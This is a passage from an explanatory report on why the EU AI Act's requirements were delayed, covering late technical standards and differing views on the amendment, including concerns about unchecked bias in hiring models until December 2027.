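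One reason for the delay was that the official technical standards were not ready. Developers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, when the timeline was last updated, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

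Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the EU's AI Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment delayed the act's requirements without fixing them. Supporters of the act have the opposite reason to be disappointed, because European employers can use hiring models until December 2027 without the act requiring anyone to check the training data for bias. European laws against discrimination still apply, but a rejected applicant who wants to use them first has to find out that a model was involved.
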